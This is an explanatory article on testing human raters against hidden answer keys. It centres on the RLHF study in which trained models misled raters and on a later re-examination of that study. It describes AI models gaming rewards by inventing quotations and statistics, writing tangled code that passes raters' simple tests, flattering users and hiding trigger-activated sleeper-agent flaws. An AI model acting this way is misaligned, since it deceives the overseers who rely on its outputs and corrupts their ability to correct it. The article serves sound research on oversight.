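# Testing human raters against known answers: how tasks with hidden answer keys measure the gap between approval and correctness

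## What does it mean to compare raters' approval with verified correctness?

Testing human raters against known answers is a research method for measuring how often people accept wrong work from an AI system. An experimenter has a language model (a system that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) attempt tasks whose answers are already known. People, called raters, then judge each attempt as correct or incorrect without seeing those answers. The known answers, or whatever else determines correctness, are the answer key, and the verified verdict on each attempt is its gold label. The experimenter counts the raters' mistakes by comparing their verdicts with the gold labels. Ordinary chatbot use doesn't provide this count, because a user who accepts a wrong answer often never finds out.

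The count matters because developers use people's judgments to train language models and to help decide which model to release. If raters accept some wrong answers, a model can earn better ratings either by being right more often or by making errors that raters are less likely to notice. Developers can't tell from ratings alone which of these has happened.

### How ratings train and evaluate a model

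People's judgments enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a model to respond to questions and instructions. They then show people several answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. Finally, the first model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this step because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.

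An early experiment showed that training on human judgments can teach a robot a real skill, but can also teach it to do something that only looks correct. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, each a choice between two short video clips. Another robot, whose task was to grasp objects, learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this fault by adding thick lines to the scene to help people estimate depth.

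RLHF is now one stage of training among several. When a program can check the answer, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for passing the check. According to Lambert, preference training is still largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify.

Ratings are also used to judge whether a finished model is good, so the same weakness can affect both training and evaluation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company launched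 it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The episode doesn't measure correctness, because the fault was excessive agreeableness rather than factual error. But it involved user approval in both training and the decision to release, and approval before launch was a poor check on a model trained partly on approval.

### Why a verdict can differ from the truth

A rater's preference for an answer doesn't show that the answer is correct. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. Asking raters directly whether an answer is correct removes that ambiguity, but they can still get it wrong. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on the human side of training AI systems, says this can happen because people have biases, lack specialist knowledge, or face questions that take more thought than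 they can manage, especially in a short time. It adds that correctness sometimes depends on a community's customs, which individual members may not report accurately.

An answer's tone can also affect whether raters notice its errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of people score model outputs for overall quality and another group mark specific errors. Refusals to answer lowered the quality scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked a subset of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The researchers concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. Still, if a confident tone hides errors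 from raters, training on their ratings rewards a model for sounding confident whether or not it is right.

Any experiment on this problem therefore has to keep three quantities apart. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, define them as three different rewards:

- The *gold label*, which they call the oracle reward, is what developers actually want the model to achieve, such as a correct answer or a working program.
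- The *human rating* is the verdict of a person, typically one individual with limited time.
- The *training stand-in* is a cheap automatic substitute for the human rating, usually the score from a reward model.

The stand-in has the weaknesses of the ratings it is based on and can add some of its own. A model may exploit a flaw in the stand-in without fooling any people. For example, Wen and colleagues cite a summarization system that scored high on an automatic measure with barely readable summaries, which any reader would reject. It is more worrying when a wrong answer gets a high score from the stand-in and a person also accepts it. Detecting this requires fresh human ratings and gold labels for the same outputs, which Wen and colleagues collected for models before and after RLHF.

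### Four outcomes and five rates

A rater can accept a right answer, reject a right answer, accept a wrong answer or reject a wrong answer. Counting these outcomes gives five rates:

- **Correctness** is the share of outputs that are right by the gold labels.
- **Approval** is the share of outputs that raters accept as correct.
- The **true positive rate** (TPR) is the share of right outputs that raters accept.
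- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept.
- The **evaluation error rate** is the share of all verdicts that disagree with the gold label. It covers wrong outputs accepted and right outputs rejected.

A false positive rate of 40% means that raters accept 40 of every 100 wrong answers. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of all verdicts that are mistaken or the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but those shares have different denominators.

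A short derivation links approval to the other rates. Let p stand for correctness. Right answers make up a share p of all outputs, and raters accept a fraction TPR of them, which contributes p × TPR to approval. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − p, and raters accept a fraction FPR of those. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so the two contributions add up to the whole:

approval = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

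Statisticians have long used this identity to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship and applies it to language models used as raters. The algebra is the same for human raters.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, both before and after a round of training. The third column below shows a separate case, also with 50 right answers.

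| | Before training | After training | Separate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 40 | 42 | 40 |
| Right answers rejected | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 32 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 30 | 18 | 40 |
| Correctness | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Approval | 60% | 74% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 84% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 64% | 20% |
| Evaluation error rate | 30% | 40% | 20% |

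Before training, the identity gives an approval rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. After training, it gives 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.74. Approval has risen by 14 percentage points, but the model is no better at the task. Of the 14 extra acceptances per 100 answers, 12 went to wrong answers.

A developer who saw only the approval figures could draw a badly mistaken conclusion. Suppose she had measured the raters carefully before training and assumed that they still accepted 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Solving the identity for correctness gives

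p = (approval − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

and with approval at 74% she would put correctness at 85%. The true figure is 50%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for LLM raters, with the two rates estimated on a sample that has trusted labels. It copes with a change in the share of right answers. It fails if the wrong answers themselves have become more convincing, unless someone measures the rates again on the new outputs.

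### Why the gap alone is not enough

The gap between approval and correctness is the share of all outputs that raters wrongly accept minus the share they wrongly reject, while the evaluation error rate is the sum of those two shares. The gap can therefore be small even when raters make many mistakes. In the separate case, raters judge 100 answers, accepting 10 wrong ones and rejecting 10 right ones, so the gap is zero although they misjudge 20 answers.

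Approval can even understate correctness. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its approval rate matches the share of correct answers when 75% are right. When fewer are right, approval is too high because the judge wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects. When more are right, the reverse happens and approval is too low. A small gap may therefore mean only that a model's accuracy is near the point where the two rates match.

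The evaluation error rate alone does not show whether raters were too trusting or too suspicious. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models, using online research. Individual verdicts matched the gold label 75.1% of the time, a substantial error rate of about 25%, and a majority vote of the raters matched it 80.6% of the time. The gold labels also came from people, whom the researchers describe as high-quality raters. If a gold label is mistaken, a rater who judged the sentence correctly is counted as wrong.

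A rise in the true positive rate also isn't good news on its own. In the invented example, it rose from 80% to 84% while raters became much worse at catching errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a real case in which showing users the model's reasoning trace made them accept more answers, both correct and incorrect, which is different from getting better at telling them apart. In any study in this area, I would look first at the false positive rate and then at the true positive rate.

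### Tasks with a hidden answer

All of these rates require gold labels, because without them there is no way to tell whether a rater's judgment was right. But human judgment matters most where no gold labels exist, since developers who have them can train against them directly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes a way around this for debate, a set-up in which two advocates argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Experiments would start in domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. Likewise, when a rater looks at a single answer, the task must be one that the experimenter can check but the rater cannot check reliably under the conditions of the experiment.

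Most of these tasks involve long documents, programming or mathematics. With long documents, the rater judges an answer about a text that is hard to read closely in the time available, and the key comes from people who read the text without a time limit. In programming, the rater judges whether code solves a stated problem, and the key is a set of hidden unit tests, which automatically check the program's output on particular inputs. In mathematics, the rater judges a solution, and the key is a known final answer or a checked proof.

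The experimenter puts raters at a disadvantage by restricting, among other things, their time and their access to evidence. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a question about a passage and ten for a program. Access to evidence covers whether raters can read the source text, run the code or search the web. With unlimited time and full evidence, many raters could work out the answer for themselves, and the experiment would mostly measure how patient they were.

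The remaining condition is difficulty, which depends partly on how much the raters already know. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes a "sandwich" arrangement for fact-checking, in which the raters are weaker than an AI assistant and the assistant is weaker than expert fact-checkers. The wrong answers must also be plausible, or raters will easily reject them.

The choice of questions can greatly change how often raters approve right and wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When participants saw a model's answer without an explanation or sources, they agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. At those rates, approval would fall as correctness rose, from 78.2% for a model that was always wrong to 67.2% for one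 that was always right. The researchers attribute this reversal to their selection of questions and do not expect it to hold in general. A false positive rate therefore describes raters on a particular set of tasks under particular limits, and a comparison between two models is fair only if the tasks and limits are the same for both.

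## What happened when models were trained on human approval and graded against an answer key?

Wen and colleagues directly tested whether RLHF widens the gap between approval and correctness. They had people judge models' outputs before and after RLHF and compared the verdicts with an answer key. In all three versions of the experiment, raters approved more outputs after the training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct, and raters accepted far more of the wrong ones. A later re-examination of the code found that, in the training on long documents, the model never received most of the text it needed to answer correctly. The experiment still measured real mistakes by raters, but it is much less clear that ordinary RLHF would have produced them.

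### Intended and unintended misleading

Earlier researchers had deliberately made models mislead people. One group instructed a model to deceive its readers. Another trained "sleeper agents", models that write subtly flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the request. A third trained a model on rewards designed to be easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues call such behavior I-Sophistry, where the I stands for "intended". They contrast it with U-Sophistry, unintended misleading behavior that appears with ordinary rewards, training data and prompts. Skeptics argue that misleading AI would not emerge naturally, and experiments on models built to mislead can't refute that argument.

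Unintended misleading is also harder for a model to learn. During RLHF, only the training stand-in scores the model's outputs, so the model can learn to mislead its later human judges only through tricks that work on both. Wen and colleagues expected some tricks to carry over to people because the stand-in inherits raters' weaknesses, such as a liking for rhetoric.

A detector that works on models deliberately trained to mislead may miss models whose misleading behavior was unintended. Other researchers had caught a sleeper agent's flawed programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on incorrect programs from their own RLHF model, but it did little better than guessing, even after they added a small neural network and searched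 over many settings. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent switches between two modes, which leaves an internal trace, while a model that has simply learned to write plausible programs has no such switch.

### How the models learned

For questions about long documents, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a collection of algorithm problems. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all of the problem's hidden unit tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

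Training began with imitation. Llama-2-7B, a small general-purpose model from Meta, learned from 531 examples how to answer a QuALITY question and argue for the choice. DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small programming model, learned from 2,148 solutions to APPS problems. Wen and colleagues then applied RLHF with three different rewards, two for QuALITY and one for programming:

- The *task-specific reward model* learned from 8,525 examples of human verdicts on answers to QuALITY questions, each with an argument by a person or by GPT-4. The people who gave these verdicts had no time limit.
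- The *general reward model* learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two models and choose the better reply.
- The *programming reward* was a simple rule, because there were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the initial model could pass.

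The programming rule came from a pilot study in which raters checked each program by writing an average of 2.4 tests, usually with simple inputs. The rule is crude, but it predicted raters' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another and only 0.49 with the full set of hidden tests, so passing the two easiest tests predicted a rater's approval better than correctness did.

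The last step used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm that adjusts the model in small increments. This training did not use the verdicts from the main study, which came later.

### Who judged the outputs

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and kept 35. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For programming they hired 20 people and kept 10, all students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. Every candidate first judged 10 practice outputs. The researchers dropped readers who were very inaccurate, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. They also dropped programmers who were careless with their tests or appeared to have pasted in answers from ChatGPT. This filtering probably made the remaining raters harder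 to fool than an ordinary crowd.

The main study covered 250 questions for each task and took 150 hours of human work. Readers had three minutes and could see the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. The researchers disabled copying in the programming interface to make it harder for raters to paste the code into a chatbot.

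No rater judged the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Familiarity with a question or a belief that the newer model is better therefore can't explain a difference between the two sets of verdicts.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

The changes in the first two rows are in percentage points.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward model | QuALITY, general reward model | Programming |
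|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Change in correctness | little or none | −1.8 | little or none |
| Evaluation error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The rows for correctness and errors show where the extra approval came from. Adding approval to the evaluation error rate and subtracting correctness cancels out the right outputs and leaves the wrong outputs accepted, counted twice. So, as shares of all outputs:

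wrong outputs accepted = (approval + evaluation error rate − correctness) / 2

The same formula works for changes. With the general reward model, Wen and colleagues report changes of +9.4 points in approval, +7.4 in rater error and −1.8 in correctness. Wrong answers accepted therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 per 100 outputs, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in approval. In programming, if correctness stayed level, raters accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and no additional correct ones.

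The task-specific reward model had the smallest gain in approval, 6 points, but the largest rise in rater errors. Assuming again that correctness stayed level, raters accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 outputs and about 5 fewer right ones. Both changes add to the errors, but they partly cancel in the approval figure.

After that training, the raters' evaluation error rate was 58.5%. Each question had two options, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. The raters did worse than that even though they had the passage. With 250 questions, the margin for chance is a few percentage points, so it is uncertain exactly how much worse than guessing they did, but there is no sign that reading the passage helped them.

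Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both the initial model and the trained model got wrong, so the trained model couldn't look more misleading just by failing on different questions. This left only about 100 questions in each comparison. Rises of 18 to 24 points are large enough to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size, but the estimates are imprecise.

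Raters also reported how confident they were. After RLHF, more readers accepted wrong answers with full confidence. Programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence instead, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs. The confidence figures are rough, since the payment scheme discouraged raters from choosing "unsure".

### What made the wrong outputs convincing

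Wen and colleagues read the raters' reasons for their verdicts alongside the models' outputs. On QuALITY, both the initial and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model did so more convincingly. When asked what redirecting money toward open-access journals could achieve, both models chose the wrong option. The initial model gave a general argument about subscriptions and fees, while the trained model supplied invented quotations full of statistics. A rater wrote: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

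Checking the passage did not always help raters, because the trained model also picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. One question about a science-fiction story was whether beings called Belphins were robots or aliens. Both models quoted the story in support of the wrong answer. A rater noticed that the initial model's quotation did not prove its point, but accepted that the trained model's argument had the evidence it needed.

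The initial model also sometimes began by arguing for one option and ended by arguing for the other, which exposed the error. The trained model argued for the same option throughout. It still made faulty causal inferences, but they were subtler and raters caught them less often.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that a rater wrote, usually three to five, while the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first. One task was to find the longest word outside parentheses in a line of text and count the words inside them. The trained model's program passed four tests from its rater, who accepted it with full confidence, but only 26.8% of the hidden tests.

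A program that passed its rater's tests could be less correct than one in which a rater found a fault. In another problem, the program had to determine whether two parallel lines could cover a set of points. The initial model's program passed 58.1% of the hidden tests. It was clearly laid out, and its rater saw without running it that it missed a case. The trained model's program passed only 32.6% of the hidden tests, but its logic was so tangled that its rater relied on three tests, all of which it passed.

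Wen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common each pattern was. Measurements of the code do support the point about readability. After RLHF, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more branching paths. They were also less likely to contain the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. A rater who has ten minutes and can't follow the code can do little except test it, and the training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests.

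### Effort, unusual raters and a control run

Wen and colleagues checked whether raters had tried less hard after RLHF and whether a few gullible people had distorted the averages. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. The evidence on effort is weaker for QuALITY. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, so they didn't quit early, but their times can't show who read more carefully.

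On QuALITY, error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one. In programming, they rose for nine of the ten raters. If training had no effect, the probability of such a rise would be 0.003 for each QuALITY set-up and 0.049 for programming. The programming result is the least secure of the three on this test because it rests on so few people.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the stand-in with the gold label, rewarding a QuALITY answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed all the hidden tests. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. False positives increased much less than with the stand-ins. The QuALITY reward did not encourage good explanations, and the arguments were often unconvincing and raters tended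 to choose "unsure". Programmers became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

The control makes it unlikely that every kind of reinforcement learning would have misled the raters equally, because the choice of reward made a large difference. The control does not show what was wrong with the stand-ins, which became the central question when other researchers looked at the code.

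### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the experiment but came to question it. They reran the training on QuALITY with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while correctness fell slightly. But their trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The initial model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time. A model that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time on two-option questions, however well it argues.

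Chandna and colleagues suggest that the model was rarely given enough of the story to answer the questions. The training code kept only the opening of each passage, in a prompt of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the length of the average passage. To find out how much this mattered, they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question unambiguously. GPT-4o judged that it did not in about 86–88% of cases. GPT-4o can misjudge, though it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full text. The test was also strict, since partial evidence can still help a model guess.

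The reward models had even less information. During PPO, both received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but none of the story. They could score only how plausible the argument sounded, because they couldn't check its quotations or whether it fit the passage. The model in training often lacked the information to answer correctly, so inventing persuasive evidence was an obvious way to get a higher score.

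The programming set-up had milder versions of the same fault. It cut off about 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the length limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would help explain why raters found the code hard to read. They did not test this, and in the December 2025 version of their critique they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the programming effect.

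### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the QuALITY training with the general reward model, making three changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that can take in much longer texts. They also revised the instructions so that the model reasoned before answering and the reward model received more guidance on judging evidence. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

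Because three things had changed at once, the researchers kept the newer model and the revised instructions but again shortened the story for the model and hid it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that the original training prevented the model from learning the task.

The same comparison also weakens Chandna and colleagues' conclusion that the original pattern, in which reward rose while correctness fell, was due entirely to the missing text. Correctness did not fall in the later run where the text was still missing, so the newer model or the revised instructions must have contributed. The researchers did not have the computing budget to find out which, as each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days.

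The comparison also defines the problem more narrowly than Wen and colleagues did. They were looking for approval that rises out of proportion to correctness, which can happen even if correctness doesn't fall. A model whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive would still mislead people. No one collected human verdicts on the outputs of these new runs, so it is unknown whether raters would have accepted more of the wrong answers.

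### Was the missing text a mistake or part of the design?

Chandna and colleagues regard the missing text as two major bugs and argue that the misleading in the experiment was closer to intended than unintended. Wen's side disagreed, and the first author explained that the reward model wasn't given the story because human judges in an earlier debate study weren't given it either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations came from the story. Without the story or that tool, a judge can't tell invented quotations from real ones.

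Members of the original team gave a fuller reply with the December 2025 version of the critique. They described the experiment as a "model organism", a system built deliberately to study a problem, and said the flaws in the reward models were part of its design. They maintained that the effect on raters was unintended, because they had not instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. Hiding the story from the reward model, they said, simulated real supervision, where people lack the time to check a long document for every answer. They defended the shortened passages by pointing out that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still face this problem.

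The reply is persuasive that Wen and colleagues did not set out to produce a misleading model. Nothing suggests that they did, and a flawed reward is not the same as an instruction to deceive. The reply is less persuasive about whether the training was realistic. The paper presented it as a standard RLHF pipeline, in contrast to studies that rely on unusual engineering. But even with only three minutes, the study's human raters could look up a quotation or read part of the passage, while the reward model could do neither. Developers may well make this kind of mistake, but an experiment that contains it measures the effect of RLHF when the reward model lacks crucial information.

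Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions these choices, which is slightly too strong for the task-specific reward model. An appendix table in the paper lists that model's inputs as the question, the options and the answer with its argument, but not the passage. However, the table also omits the passage from the inputs to the model in training, which did receive the opening of the story, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand. The table doesn't indicate that the code shortened the passages.

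Correctness rose in the control run with the true reward, which is compatible with the criticism that the model lacked the necessary text for most questions. Some shortened passages did contain the answer, others may have held useful hints, and right and wrong options may differ in wording that a model can learn to recognize. Training on the gold label rewarded the model for using any of these. Training on a reward model without access to the story gave it much less incentive to do so.

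The control supports the claim that the stand-ins caused the problem, but not a particular explanation of why. Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to human weaknesses that the reward models had picked up from ratings, while Chandna and colleagues attribute it to the missing story. Both explanations predict that the gold label would do better, so the control can't distinguish between them. A run with the original model, the full story and an otherwise unchanged reward model could have done so, but Llama-2-7B can take in only 4,096 tokens at once, fewer than the average passage contains.

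### Which findings still stand

A fault in the training code wouldn't invalidate the false positive rates, because they measure how often people accepted wrong outputs with the passage or the running program in front of them. The comparison before and after training also holds for these particular models, because the raters didn't know which outputs came from which version. The study shows that careful people can miss errors in persuasive text, and that training can make those errors harder to catch.

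It is still unclear whether ordinary RLHF causes a rise of this size. The two QuALITY results are weak evidence that it does, because the model and its reward both lacked information that a competent developer would try to provide. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups, but the task-specific reward model lacked the same information, so its result deserves the same caution. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. But they argue that this experiment probably exaggerates the effect in standard training on paid raters' judgments.

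The programming result has held up better. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running each program, so it carried real information about correctness. But the reward was a fixed rule with two easy tests, which makes the set-up closer to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with too few tests, than to RLHF with a reward model. The result is good evidence that training against a weak automatic check can lead a model to write incorrect programs that people also accept, and only indirect evidence about training on human ratings.

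Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study after the corrected run, so it is also unclear whether that model's wrong answers became more convincing. Its accuracy rose to 72%, which shows that it learned the task, but 28 of every 100 answers were still wrong. As an illustration, if raters accepted 70% of those wrong answers, the rate in the original experiment after training with the same kind of reward model, they would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 answers. With a model that is right half the time and has a false positive rate of 47%, they would accept about 23. Raters would therefore accept fewer wrong answers from the more accurate model, but each of its errors would be harder to catch. Only new human verdicts on the corrected model's wrong answers could show whether that happened.

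## What may raters see when the truth lies in a long document?

Wen and colleagues gave their raters access to the whole passage, but only for three minutes. Other researchers have used questions from the same collection but hidden the passage, so people had to rely on short quotations and what an advocate told them. The time limit simulates a rater who is rushed, while the hidden passage simulates one who lacks the knowledge to check an answer. People make different kinds of mistakes in the two setups, so a result from one may not hold in the other.

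### Building QuALITY

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that a person could answer after reading a text but not after skimming it. They gathered 381 texts, mostly science-fiction stories, averaging 5,159 tokens. They hired 22 writers, most of whom had a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a text in full and wrote ten questions about it, each with four answer options.

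Three or five other people then answered each question after reading the text with no time limit. They also reported whether the question had one clearly best answer and which wrong option was most tempting. The gold label is the majority choice among these readers and the writer. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority answer and questions that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620.

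Five more readers attempted each question with only 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for a word, then 5 seconds to choose an answer. Questions that most of them missed went into a subset called HARD, which makes up half of the collection. Writers earned a bonus for each question that careful readers answered as intended and most hurried readers missed, which gave them a reason to write wrong options that would look right to someone skimming.

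The hurried readers' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because they had learned to search more cleverly. The HARD label is therefore relative, and some questions from the early rounds may be in the subset only because their readers were still inexperienced.

### From four options to two

Debate experiments need two answers, one for each advocate, so researchers keep only the right answer and the best distractor of the four options. Wen and colleagues did the same for RLHF. With two options, a rater who rejects the model's answer has in effect chosen the other one.

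The wrong option also has to be tempting so that a model will keep defending it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that language models often conceded when told to defend a plainly false answer, which leaves the judge with nothing to decide. The best distractors in QuALITY cause fewer concessions because a long story usually contains some lines that seem to support them.

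Readers did not agree closely on which wrong option was the best distractor (0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the choice affects how hard the question is. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took some wrong options from the votes of careful readers and others from the mistakes of hurried ones. People who then had 90 seconds with the passage were right 62.5% of the time when only the careful readers had favored the wrong option, and 70.2% when only the hurried readers had. Parrish and colleagues had expected the opposite and had no good explanation for it.

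### How secure are the labels?

Pang and colleagues tested their labels by giving each of 367 questions to three new readers, again without a time limit. The majority answer matched the gold label on 93.5% of questions overall and 89.1% of HARD questions. The mismatches must include both mistakes by the new readers and faults in the labels, but the figures don't show how many there are of each.

A second check came from debaters who had studied the stories to argue about them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used only HARD questions on which every careful reader had agreed. After each debate, they asked the debaters whether the official answer was correct. The debaters called about 10% of the questions completely ambiguous and leaned toward calling the official answer wrong in another 3%. Treating each ambiguous question as a coin toss,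 Michael and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would match the official answers only about 92.5% of the time. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long texts, also corrected or deleted some QuALITY questions because of annotation errors.

A perfect rater would therefore still appear to make seven or eight mistakes in every 100 verdicts. This matters for absolute error rates, especially low ones, but much less for comparing two models on the same questions, as Wen and colleagues did for false positives. In such a comparison, a bad label counts against the raters with both models.

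The answer options also contain clues to the right answer. The best language model that Pang and colleagues trained on other questions and tested without the text chose the right option 43.3% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four. This supports the suspicion that Wen and colleagues' control model could have improved partly by learning how right answers tend to sound.

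### The whole passage for a short time

Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a person who can consult the source but can't read all of it. They paid 14 writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a passage, using up to 500 characters and one to three short extracts from the passage. The writers earned a larger bonus for persuading someone of a wrong answer than of a right one. Then 194 online workers answered the questions with 90 seconds of access to the passage. Some had only the passage, some also had the extracts for both answers, and some had the passage, the extracts and the arguments.

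On about half of the questions, careful and hurried readers had picked out the same wrong option. Accuracy on these questions was 68.0% with the passage alone, 73.3% with extracts, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. The ranking was the same on the remaining questions, so the extracts helped but adding arguments did not.

Extracts were useful partly because workers could click on one to see where it appeared in the story. But the number of extracts alone could also sway workers. Each additional extract supporting an option made workers who saw arguments 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose it, compared with workers who had only the passage.

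The arguments may have failed because the two writers worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a counter-argument to each side. They also kept only the better half of 32 judges, allowed five minutes per judgment and let judges abstain. Judges who had the passage and extracts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Judges who also had the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and it did not favor the arguments. When Parrish and colleagues made abstaining more attractive, the share of wrong answers was about 13% with or without the arguments.

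In the RLHF experiment, Wen and colleagues' raters were right on only 57–59% of QuALITY questions before any RLHF, although they had three minutes. Parrish and colleagues' online workers did better with half the time and no argument. The comparison is loose because the questions differed and Wen and colleagues counted an "unsure" verdict as a rejection. But it suggests that a hurried reader can do worse with a single argument for one answer than with no argument, and that arguments for both sides roughly cancel out.

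### Quotations in place of the passage

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, who saw only the question, the two options and whatever the advocates wrote. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted text that came word for word from the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. By the end of an average debate between people, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story.

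Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate defends one answer, right or wrong with equal probability, and the judge decides whether to believe it. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge received the same amount of material in both. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since one possibly unreliable expert tries to win the approval of one person who can't check the answer. The advocates were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, or GPT-4.

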